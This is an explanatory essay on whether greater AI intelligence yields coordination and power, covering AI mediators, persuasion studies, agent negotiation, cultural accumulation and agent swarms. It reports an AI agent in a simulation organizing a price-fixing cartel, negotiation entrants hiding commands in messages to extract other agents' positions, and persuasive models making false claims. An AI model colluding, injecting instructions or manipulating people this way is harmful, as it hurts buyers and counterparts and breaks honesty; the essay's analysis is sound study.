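More recent agents have shown that they can organize others. Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines. In February 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as it could, had talked its three competitors into fixing prices at $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. The model also steered them toward expensive suppliers.

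Forming a cartel takes coordination that people find difficult, since each member gains by undercutting the rest. An AI that can hold a cartel together probably has some of the skills needed to hold a climate agreement together. But a cartel helps sellers and harms buyers, so more intelligence could produce more coordination without producing the kind that people should want.

### AI as a mediator

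An AI could also help people agree without taking a side itself. The best-known test of this is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind describe in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that free and fair discussion could bring people to agreement.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements meant to express what the group has in common. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from those predicted rankings. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

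In total, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher on average after the discussion. Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

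A 56 percent preference is a modest win, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group can converge on something false. Its main advantage is probably scale, since a skilled human mediator can listen to a dozen people but not to the hundreds of thousands in a city. In early 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents online what they wanted for its future, and nearly 8,000 of them submitted or voted on about 4,000 ideas. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarized the results. More than half of the ideas won support from at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. Residents agreed on much more than local politics would have suggested, though they didn't have to pay for the ideas they supported.

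AI can improve a conversation without bringing people closer to agreement. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some chats, an AI suggested more polite or understanding ways to phrase a message before the person sent it. People whose partners had this help felt better about the conversation and respected the other side's views more, but their opinions on guns stayed the same. That may be enough in a city where a majority decision binds everyone, but not where a group such as shopkeepers can veto it.

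### AI as a persuader

Unlike a mediator, who looks for something people already accept, a persuader tries to change what they accept. If AI becomes much better than people at persuasion, Fukuyama's distinction between finding a solution and carrying it out would weaken, because getting people to go along would be another problem that can be solved with intelligence. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority.

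In the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent. Making the model larger or giving it information about the person had less effect. The most effective technique was to make many factual claims, and the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

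That finding counts against the assumption that persuasive power simply rises with intelligence, since a model of middling ability with the right training can be more persuasive than a more capable model without it. But critics can take little reassurance from this, because the training is cheap.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change votes. Two months before the 2024 American election, they asked people to chat with an AI that favored one of the candidates. The AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than political advertisements usually have. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. *Believe Me*, a post in the newsletter Restructured News, quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,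 on four other experiments with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. Clark says that AI systems are now better than humans at persuading people through text, with consequences in the real world.

There is a theoretical reason to expect more of this. Wojtowicz's *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* treats persuasion as a search through many facts for a combination that would change a particular listener's mind. Wojtowicz proves that this search is "NP-hard", which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, but that a listener can easily follow the argument once someone has found it. Trial lawyers and campaign strategists have been expensive because they do this search by hand, and machines can do it for less money. The proof also suggests a limit, because even a very powerful searcher would find some listeners hard to persuade, and no combination of facts will change the minds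 of others.

A weakness of most of these experiments is that the listener loses nothing by being persuaded. A shopkeeper who expects to lose $1,500 from roadworks has a reason to resist that a survey participant doesn't. Shopkeepers would also hear from other people, and possibly from an AI working for the other side. If everyone has an equally good persuader, their advantages may cancel out.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that believing a very capable AI will usually be in people's interest, because it will usually be right. People already trust doctors and accountants on this basis. The AI would therefore not be like a salesman working on a reluctant customer, and the question will be whether people notice when something is wrong. An AI that had given a mayor good advice for five years might not need to persuade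 anyone, because its intelligence would have earned it the trust that Fukuyama says machines lack.

### Cheaper deals

Even people who can't be persuaded may accept a deal, but many good deals never happen because arranging them costs too much. Suppose replacing the pipes under a district would be worth $50 to each of 2,000 residents, or $100,000 in all, and would cost 40 shopkeepers $1,500 each in lost business, or $60,000 in all. The residents could compensate the shopkeepers and still be $40,000 better off. But if contacting everyone, hearing them out and drawing up an agreement costs $25 per person, the negotiations cost $51,000, which is more than the deal would gain. At $1 per person, they cost $2,040 and the deal is worth making.

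Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, bases a vision of society on this point in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). Each person would have an AI agent that represented their preferences and could bargain with other people's agents over things like noise, pollution or building work. Governments now make general rules about these things partly because they can't ask everyone. With agents, neighbors could often reach agreements that suited them better. The state would still define rights, enforce agreements and forbid some things altogether.

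Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, has sketched more specific coordination tools, including AI facilitators for group decisions, automated negotiation, very cheap arbitration, and confidential monitoring, in which an AI inspects something private and reports only whether the owner is keeping an agreement. Such an AI could serve as the trusted auditor that hard bargains often lack. For example, it might examine the finances of a union's members, report only whether an offer was fair, and then delete what it had seen. Forethought also recognizes that people planning a coup could use coordination tools, and it tries to identify the ones that favor defense.

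*Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?*, a short LessWrong post, goes further in suggesting that better coordination could arrive before superintelligence, because language models are good at collecting messy information and passing it to whoever needs it. For example, a software company might have an AI watch how its programmers fix bugs and tell the next programmer who meets the same one. The idea is openly speculative, and the post predicts that people will resist because these systems work better the more they invade privacy. One commenter argued that humans have been trying very hard to solve coordination problems for a long time, so these will probably be among the last problems anyone solves. The post's example also covers only the easy part of coordination, which is circulating information among people who share a goal, in this case employees of one firm who all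 want the bugs fixed.

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents bargain. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm, friendly agents did better overall, while domineering ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants hid commands in their messages to make the other agent reveal its bargaining position, a trick with no human equivalent. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had agents buy and sell consumer goods. Stronger models got better deals at the expense of weaker ones, and some agents went over their budgets or accepted prices that made no sense.

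*Project Deal* (2026) describes a version that Anthropic ran with real people and goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then haggled for them. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. In a comparison of models, employees whose agents ran on a stronger model got better prices, and those with weaker agents did not notice that they were doing worse.

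AI agents can already make small deals easily. But if each person's result depends on the quality of their agent, easy bargaining could steadily move money from people with poor agents to people with good ones. A tenant whose agent bargains with a landlord's agent is in a weaker position than the employees, who were trading spare belongings and could walk away.

Making negotiation easier doesn't remove the incentive to hide what a deal is worth to you. In the district with the old pipes, the residents have to raise at least $60,000, or $30 each. A resident who would gain $50 can tell their agent to claim that new pipes are worth only $5 and hope that the other 1,999 will pay, and a faithful agent will do it. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) showed in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that when everyone must consent, the chance of carrying out a worthwhile project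 like this can fall toward zero as the number of people grows. Governments normally solve this problem by taxing everyone, whether or not they agree. That requires authority, so Krier's agents would make the city's government more useful but wouldn't replace it.

### Predicting people and bargaining with them

Trivedi and colleagues, who describe three restaurant-booking systems that leave diners without tables, offer the most developed argument against expecting intelligence to produce coordination. They criticize a method of building AI in which developers train a model on past data and test it on fixed tasks, as if the world would stay the same once the model was in use. They call this method "solipsistic" and think a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to be cooperative, however capable it is.

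Trivedi and colleagues' central claim is that an AI system that exploits regularities in people's behavior undermines itself. Suppose an AI that screens job applications finds that good employees tend to mention volunteer work. Applicants find out and all start to mention it, and within a year the pattern no longer helps identify good employees. The more a system exploits a regularity, the more reason people have to change their behavior. A more capable system exploits regularities more deeply, so Trivedi and colleagues expect people to react more sharply to it.

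One objection is that a superintelligence would also predict how people react to it. Proponents of the coordination argument answer that it cannot learn from history how people will respond to a machine unlike any before it. People who know that a machine is predicting their behavior may also act differently because of the prediction. And there are too many possible combinations of human, institutional and machine responses to work through.

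All this makes perfect foresight implausible, but coordination doesn't require it. Ek Sonn Chan could not have predicted how every household in Phnom Penh would react to a water meter, so he tried things and adjusted. A machine that kept learning from people's responses could do the same, and would no longer be solipsistic in the sense that Trivedi and colleagues object to. They recommend something similar, including tests in which the other participants adapt to the AI. Their argument is therefore a serious criticism of how companies train AI, but it doesn't establish a limit on what intelligence can do.

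Trivedi and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on prediction. People keep cooperating with an arrangement only while they accept it as legitimate. If they think someone has imposed it on them, they resist it, evade it or withdraw. A court that always reached the right verdict, but heard no evidence from the accused and gave no reasons, would soon lose the public's confidence. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that an AI can't substitute its own calculation for people's participation, even when the calculation is correct.

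This is close to what Fukuyama says about authority, and a high IQ alone doesn't solve the problem. But legitimacy can change. People accept central banks, whose decisions few of them understand, because elected governments set them up and inflation is usually tolerable. They might accept an AI arbitrator for similar reasons. Like the laws and consent on Amodei's list of limits, legitimacy constrains an AI only if the AI respects it or people can resist the AI.

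Others expect markets to produce cooperative AI without any special effort, since customers will abandon systems that cause trouble. Trivedi and colleagues reply that competition rewards cooperation only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings with identifiable partners and some way to punish cheats. The same conditions made cooperation worthwhile in the experiment by Proto and colleagues. An AI agent's owner can retrain it, rename it or run it through a shell company, so the victim of a phantom restaurant booking may not know whom to avoid next time. A law requiring agents to carry a lasting identity would help, but governments would have to pass and enforce it.

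### Who controls the mediator

Suppose a mediator finds five possible agreements, each acceptable to 80 percent of a town. One is slightly better for landlords and another for tenants. Whoever chooses which agreement to present has real power and can use it without lying. Over a hundred decisions, a small preference for landlords would shift a lot of money to them, and residents would see nothing wrong with any single agreement.

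The preference may be unintentional. Trivedi and colleagues point out that the usual way of training language models on human ratings merges many people's preferences into one, in effect using a hidden voting rule. They argue that any goal a developer gives a system ranks some values above others, on questions that democracies deliberately leave open. The Habermas Machine uses an explicit voting rule that anyone can inspect, but Google DeepMind chose the rule and trained the model that writes the drafts.

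An AI persuader can also pose as a mediator. Both talk to people at length, learn what matters to them and suggest a position they might accept. A person in the conversation would find it hard to tell whether the AI was looking for common ground or steering them toward a position chosen in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a developer can make a model much more persuasive with a little extra training, so the company that runs a town's mediator could quickly turn it into a persuader. Sensible residents who know this will trust the mediator less, which will make it less useful even if nobody abuses it.

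*Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, is more hopeful. It compares AI to the printing press, which it says made information easier to get and let people reshape society to their shared benefit. AI can also find information for its users and help them analyze it. On this view, the remedy for a biased mediator is to give residents their own AI advisers that can check it. That would help where the bias is visible in the agreement itself, though less so if every adviser came from the same two or three companies.

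The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that AI could free government from politics. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they trace the current debate about AI to 1990s science fiction and deny that even human-level AI offers the prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

### From the laboratory to parties and states

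The experiments study individuals who speak for themselves, but political negotiators mostly speak for others and have to answer to them. The Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas negotiated for four years to end a half-century war, and signed an agreement in September 2016. Six days later voters rejected it in a referendum, by 50.2 percent to 49.8. The negotiators revised the text, and the government sent it to Congress instead of back to the voters. A brilliant mediator might have shortened the talks by a year or two. To win the referendum, the mediator would have had to know what several million Colombians would tolerate, which an AI could conceivably help with, and then get both delegations to accept that as a limit.

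Political parties may not want agreement. A party losing votes to a more extreme rival can be worse off if it compromises, even on terms its own supporters like, and an AI adviser would probably tell it to refuse. In a Habermas Machine session, by contrast, everyone has agreed to spend an hour looking for common ground, and the researchers choose who takes part and what counts as success.

States, unlike experimental subjects, also aren't bound by the rules of a game. When Proto and colleagues told players that defection would earn 50 points, they could rely on that number. A state deciding whether to honor an arms agreement doesn't know the payoffs, may not find out for years whether the other side cheated, and can sometimes change the game by building a new weapon. The chance of meeting again, which made cooperation worthwhile for the more intelligent students, is also lower for a government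 that expects to lose the next election.

There is less field evidence, but it is more relevant. In 2015 Taiwan's government consulted the public on how to regulate Uber using Pol.is, a program that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. Taxi drivers and Uber's users started in opposing groups, and the software showed them which statements both groups supported, such as those on insurance and registration. The government wrote rules that reflected those statements. The organizers' process, vTaiwan, was later applied to other issues, but officials did not have to follow its results, and its use eventually declined.

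The software in Taiwan was very simple by today's standards, and the hardest step was getting a ministry to take part and then act on the result. To test AI mediation well, researchers could offer it to a random selection of city councils from a group that are stuck in disputes, then count how many disputes, with and without the offer, led to something built, paid for and still working three years later.

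## Whether human power comes from individual minds or from groups

People who warn about superintelligence often compare its arrival with humans' rise over other apes. They argue that humans dominate other apes because humans are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, although gorillas are much stronger. AI researcher Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, include a version of the argument that predicts conflict because only one species can be dominant.

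MIRI's premise that greater intelligence brings greater power relies heavily on the comparison between humans and other animals, because humans are the only species known to have outthought all the others. A rival explanation of human dominance is that people copy what others have learned, add to it, and work together in enormous numbers.

The timing of humanity's rise favors the view that its power comes from groups. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were scattered foragers. Twelve thousand years ago there were only a few million of them. Human brains have not grown since then, but the population, its knowledge and its institutions have.

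### Toddlers, toolkits and explorers

Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In the physical tasks, they had to find hidden rewards, compare quantities and choose tools. In the social tasks, they had to follow someone's gaze, understand gestures and copy solutions that an adult had demonstrated. These were the average shares of correct responses:

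| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The toddlers' brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, yet they did no better on the physical tasks. Their advantage was in learning from other people and communicating with them. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the children were watching their own species, while the apes had to learn from humans. Older children easily beat apes at physical problems, but by then they have had years of language and teaching, so it is hard to say how much of their lead comes from the brain alone.

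If knowledge accumulates in groups, larger groups should have more of it. Kline and Boyd (2010) tested this in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* by counting the kinds of tools that ten island societies used for fishing and gathering seafood. The societies had similar environments and related cultures. Six of them show the pattern and its exceptions:

| Society | Population | Kinds of tool |
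|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | 22 |
| Yap | 4,791 | 43 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | 19 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | 71 |

Among the ten Oceanian societies studied, larger populations generally had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. But Hawaii had only about five and a half times as many kinds as Malekula, with 250 times as many people. Ten societies is also a small sample, and Yap had more than twice as many kinds as the larger Trobriand Islands. *Causes of Toolkit Variation among Hunter-Gatherers* (Collard, Kemery and Banks, 2005) found no such effect of population in its sample, where the risk of running out of food predicted the toolkit better.

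The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected more vivid cases in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-stocked British ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and all 129 men still with the expedition died in a region where Inuit families raised children. The Inuit knew how to find seals' breathing holes in the ice, sew fur clothing and build snow houses. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating a fern called nardoo. Local people made nardoo safe by removing or disabling a substance in it that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers ground it into flour but left out those steps.

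Local people can lose such knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland. The survivors were no less intelligent than before, but they could no longer make kayaks or bows. They did without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them again.

These cases show that a clever person can't quickly reinvent what many generations have worked out, but they don't show that cleverness is of little use to someone who can learn from the locals. Roald Amundsen spent two winters at King William Island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. An AI trained on a large part of humanity's written knowledge is more like Amundsen than Franklin, because it too has learned from others.

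### The argument applied to AI

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace uses this history to object to the risk argument. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and from the banks, companies and communications that let him deal with them. Without any of this, a mind of merely human ability would achieve almost nothing, or in Grace's words, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

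An AI should therefore be compared with a society rather than a person. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century. So an AI somewhat smarter than any one person should not be able, by itself, to build better weapons than such a project could. Grace expects the AI's work to add to society's shared resources through the economy, as most people's work does, with the proceeds going to whoever owns the AI.

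She also doubts that intelligence decides who holds power among people. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Elephants are much smarter than gnats but don't rule them. Some tasks also leave little room to improve on what people already do, such as tic-tac-toe, where no machine can beat a competent person.

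The income figures are weak evidence, because people differ from one another far less than they differ from chimpanzees. Height matters in basketball, even though it is a poor guide to which professional players score most. The comparison of elephants and gnats doesn't help much either. Neither animal can build up knowledge over generations as people do, so it doesn't show what happens when only one side has that ability.

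Grace guesses that AI systems will easily surpass people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. That could make them better able to compete with humans than the argument from individual intelligence implies. Her objection is strongest against the scenario in which a single, somewhat superhuman AI quickly takes over the world.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any member's lifetime. For example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and they reject the idea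 of one giant machine mind. They want designers to give those agents institutions, with roles and checks like those of a courtroom.

Part of their evidence is earlier research in which Evans and others found that a single reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, works through hard problems by producing something like a debate, in which different viewpoints question and correct one another. Encouraging this conversation made the models more accurate. This supports the claim that good reasoning is social, but it gives little reason to hope that the need for cooperation will hold AI back. A model that stages its own debate gets some of the benefits of a group without having to reconcile people who want different things.

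Farrell and Shalizi draw a different conclusion from similar premises. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which builds on work with Evans and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, they call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They see a language model as a cultural technology, like a library, and a social one, like a market or a bureaucracy. They argue that someone who asks it a question is dealing, through a machine, with the many people who wrote its training text. They date the real Singularity, the point at which technology transforms human life, to the Industrial Revolution.

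This is a good account of where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't settle what the model can do. In Andon Labs' vending-machine test, Claude held together a price-fixing cartel, which a library can't do. Evans has moved somewhat from Farrell and Shalizi's position, since he and his 2026 co-authors expect most of the minds in the coming society to be "non-biological". The risk argument depends less on whether an agent is self-motivated in some deeper sense than on whether it keeps working toward an outcome when people try to stop it.

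Glen Weyl also treats power as a property of groups when he claims that superintelligence already exists in human organizations. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports one of his examples, kaizen, the Japanese practice of continual improvement. Factory managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers could then improve their own steps without learning everything about making a car.

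Weyl also stresses common knowledge, which people have when each knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act on it together only after a child laughs. Making any one spectator more intelligent, by any amount, would not have the same effect.

But organizations aren't superintelligent in the sense the risk argument requires. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. A group can build a car because the work divides into thousands of parts, but the work of choosing a chess move is harder to divide. A company can achieve far more than its best employee without being better than that employee at most kinds of thinking. A machine that was better than that employee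 at nearly all kinds of thinking would be something new, and it could also work inside a company.

Calling corporations superintelligent isn't especially reassuring. Weyl thinks digital systems become dangerous when they are separated from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps them in balance. Someone who fears AI could agree, and add that a company eventually has to respond to its customers, while an AI with its own power supply and factories might not need customers at all.

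### What brains contribute to culture

Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, but they have never built up anything like human technology. They also can't simply join a human culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. At first Gua did better than the boy on many tests, but she never learned to speak. She grew up with the same family and language as the boy, but her brain could not take full advantage of them.

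Culture does not replace intelligence as an explanation of human power, because culture depends on skills in individual minds. Those skills are why the toddlers in Herrmann's study did better than the apes. People who warn about AI can therefore argue from the ape comparison that a fairly small change in brains let one species accumulate knowledge and eventually overwhelm all the others. Perhaps a further change in minds would open another gap as large.

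Or perhaps the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that can be crossed only once, before which a species doesn't advance and after which it keeps advancing, even if slowly. On this view, an AI that learned faster than people would be ahead of them, but the gap would not be like the one between people and chimpanzees. Christiano (2018) gives another reason for caution about this comparison in *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change could produce a sudden jump. AI companies try to make every model more useful, so he expects steadier progress. Steady progress could still end with machines far ahead of people, though people would have more warning.

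Bostrom and Yudkowsky count social skill as intelligence, which removes part of the dispute. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky mocks people who say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". He also points out that early humans didn't find money lying around. If charm, strategy and bargaining are things brains do, an AI that surpassed people at everything brains do would surpass them at these too.

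That is a fair point, but Henrich's evidence is about tools and knowledge rather than social skill. The Inuit survived because they had kayaks, seal-hunting methods and people who remembered how to make and use them. Social skill can help a newcomer gain access to these things, but only if someone nearby has them.

AI systems do have access to much of what people have learned. Evans and colleagues describe training on human writing as putting accumulated culture into a form that computes. This weakens the comparison with Alice, since AI models don't start with only Stone Age knowledge. The comparison still applies to knowledge that nobody wrote down. People also learn by copying habits, working beside someone experienced, and using objects whose makers understood things that their owners don't. Grace gives the example of a factory, which lets its owner use the builders' knowledge without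 having it. She thinks AI systems could probably learn from these sources too, if people gave them the same opportunities.

### Societies of AI agents

Even if power comes from groups, AI systems can form groups. The risk argument has never required a single machine, and MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of scientists. MIRI calls it a minimum partly because computers might have better ways to share information than people do. In *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa similarly argues that what a "colony" of models can do together now matters more than what one model can do alone.

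In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the system used 10,000 agents for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. Grace wrote that only an entity on the scale of a society would produce achievements on that scale, and four years later a company could assemble something close to such an entity for less than a week.

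In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that adding more agents will achieve much more. He distinguishes speed from intelligence, arguing that more agents can solve many problems sooner but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have measured. He also reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Experiments also need chips, so the small increase in experiments may reflect a shortage of hardware as much as a limit on what agents can do together.

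Adding more agents may help little if each has only a tiny chance of solving the problem. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1 percent chance, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will succeed. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, even 10,000 agents have only about a 1 percent chance that at least one will succeed. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the odds further.

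Human culture avoids this limit because people don't all start from scratch. The Inuit developed the kayak by building on earlier work, not by having thousands of people try separately to invent it. So the important question about a swarm is whether its agents can build on one another's work over a long period. To find out, researchers could give one group of agents a shared library to add to for months, give another group the same amount of computing for separate attempts, and see whether the first group does better.

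The evidence so far is mixed. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the agents together did no better at complex reasoning than the best single models. They rarely combined what different agents knew and often failed at trivial coordination tasks. Most posts received no reply, so the agents were hardly a society. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, gave a swarm of agents a definite goal, which was to build a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, calls the result a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

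Organized teams of AI agents have done better. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites a test in which a team of Claude agents beat a single agent by 90.2 percent but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Many teams at the time relied on clever instructions, and Epoch AI expected developers to start training agents to cooperate. If that works, Moltbook will look like a poor guide to what organized agents can do.

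The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't refute Naam either. OpenAI used an internal model, so it's unclear how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the ability of each one. OpenAI released hundreds of results the following month, mostly the work of single agents. They suggest that better individual models matter a great deal, which is awkward for Naam's critics and also for anyone who thinks that power comes only from groups. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, wrote in his introduction that he wasn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so fast.

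*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a post on the network scientist Petter Holme's blog, replies to Evans and his colleagues that groups can be collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent. It suggests that the two may now cancel out, so that AI agents trained on human knowledge would get no further than people have. AI agents have since gone further in mathematics, at least. The post's advice to stop relying on analogies with human society is harder to dismiss, and it applies equally to critics who expect AI agents to quarrel as people do.

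Even a swarm of agents that cooperated perfectly might soon be limited by something other than its size. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an essay on the philosopher Magnus Vinding's website, argues that a million times as many agents writing software would run short of hardware and energy, so an intelligence explosion would require explosive growth across the whole economy. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* takes a middle position. It argues that forecasters need to know how fast technology improves our ability to use many researchers at once, but still calls an explosion probable once machines do the research.

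### The word and the facts

Some of this argument is about the word "intelligence". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal definition in 2007. If π is an agent and μ is an environment in which it can earn rewards, the agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every computable environment and gives simple ones more weight. Each agent faces the same environments from the same starting position, so resources it already has, such as an army, don't raise its score. The formula doesn't require the agent π to be a single mind, so π could be a corporation or all of humanity.

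In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience. By that standard, Bob is no more intelligent than Alice, because he has only inherited more. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, combines the two approaches, defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. He argues that even this apparently individual ability depends on what people inherit from others and on the institutions around them.

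The claim that humans dominate apes because they are more intelligent changes with the definition:

| What "intelligence" means | Does it explain human dominance? | What the right comparison for AI is |
|---|---|---|
| Solving new problems alone | Only in part | One AI with one person |
| Solving problems and learning from others | Much better, given enough time and people | AI systems with people who share the same knowledge |
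| What a whole society can work out | Almost entirely | AI systems with humanity and all its tools |

The risk argument fails if it uses the last meaning to explain why humans dominate, then switches to the first to predict that a single clever machine will. Critics make the opposite mistake when they show that a lone genius is weak and conclude that AI will be weak, because AI companies are building systems that are trained on nearly everything written and run as thousands of copies.

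Even if everyone agreed on a definition, several questions of fact would remain. Nobody knows how much useful knowledge exists only in people's habits, workshops and relationships, or how quickly AI could acquire it. Nor is it clear whether minds well beyond the human level would have as large an advantage over people as people have over chimpanzees, or only the advantage a genius has over an ordinary person. It is also uncertain whether Naam is right that large numbers of agents will keep making little progress on the hardest problems.

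Another disagreement is about social position. A person's power depends on roles such as citizen, owner, employee or president, and Grace points out that people may choose not to give AI systems these roles. Early humans, by contrast, didn't need other apes' permission to gain power, because those apes had no courts, banks or armies that humans had to join or defeat.

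## Whether slow institutions would hold back a superintelligence

Even a very capable AI system changes little until organizations such as courts, banks and hospitals use it, and they are often slow to adopt anything new. Some critics therefore expect people to have decades to adjust to advanced AI, however fast its developers improve it.

### Speed limits between invention and use

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for this view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades and think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

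They divide a technology's progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of use through a society, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organization. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention, but each later stage has its own speed limits.

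Diffusion is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 ways organizations predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or file an insurance claim. Most still rely on simple statistical formulas that are decades old, partly because complicated models are hard to check in advance. The software company Epic, for example, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

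People in ordinary offices also change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most did so rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, gave workers more freedom and changed how they hired and trained them.

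Electrification is good evidence that diffusion can be slow, but weaker evidence that intelligence couldn't have sped it up. Factory owners needed years of trial and error across many industries to learn which layout would work. A clever adviser might have shortened that search, but would have helped less with the cost of new buildings or with persuading an owner to tear down a factory that still made money.

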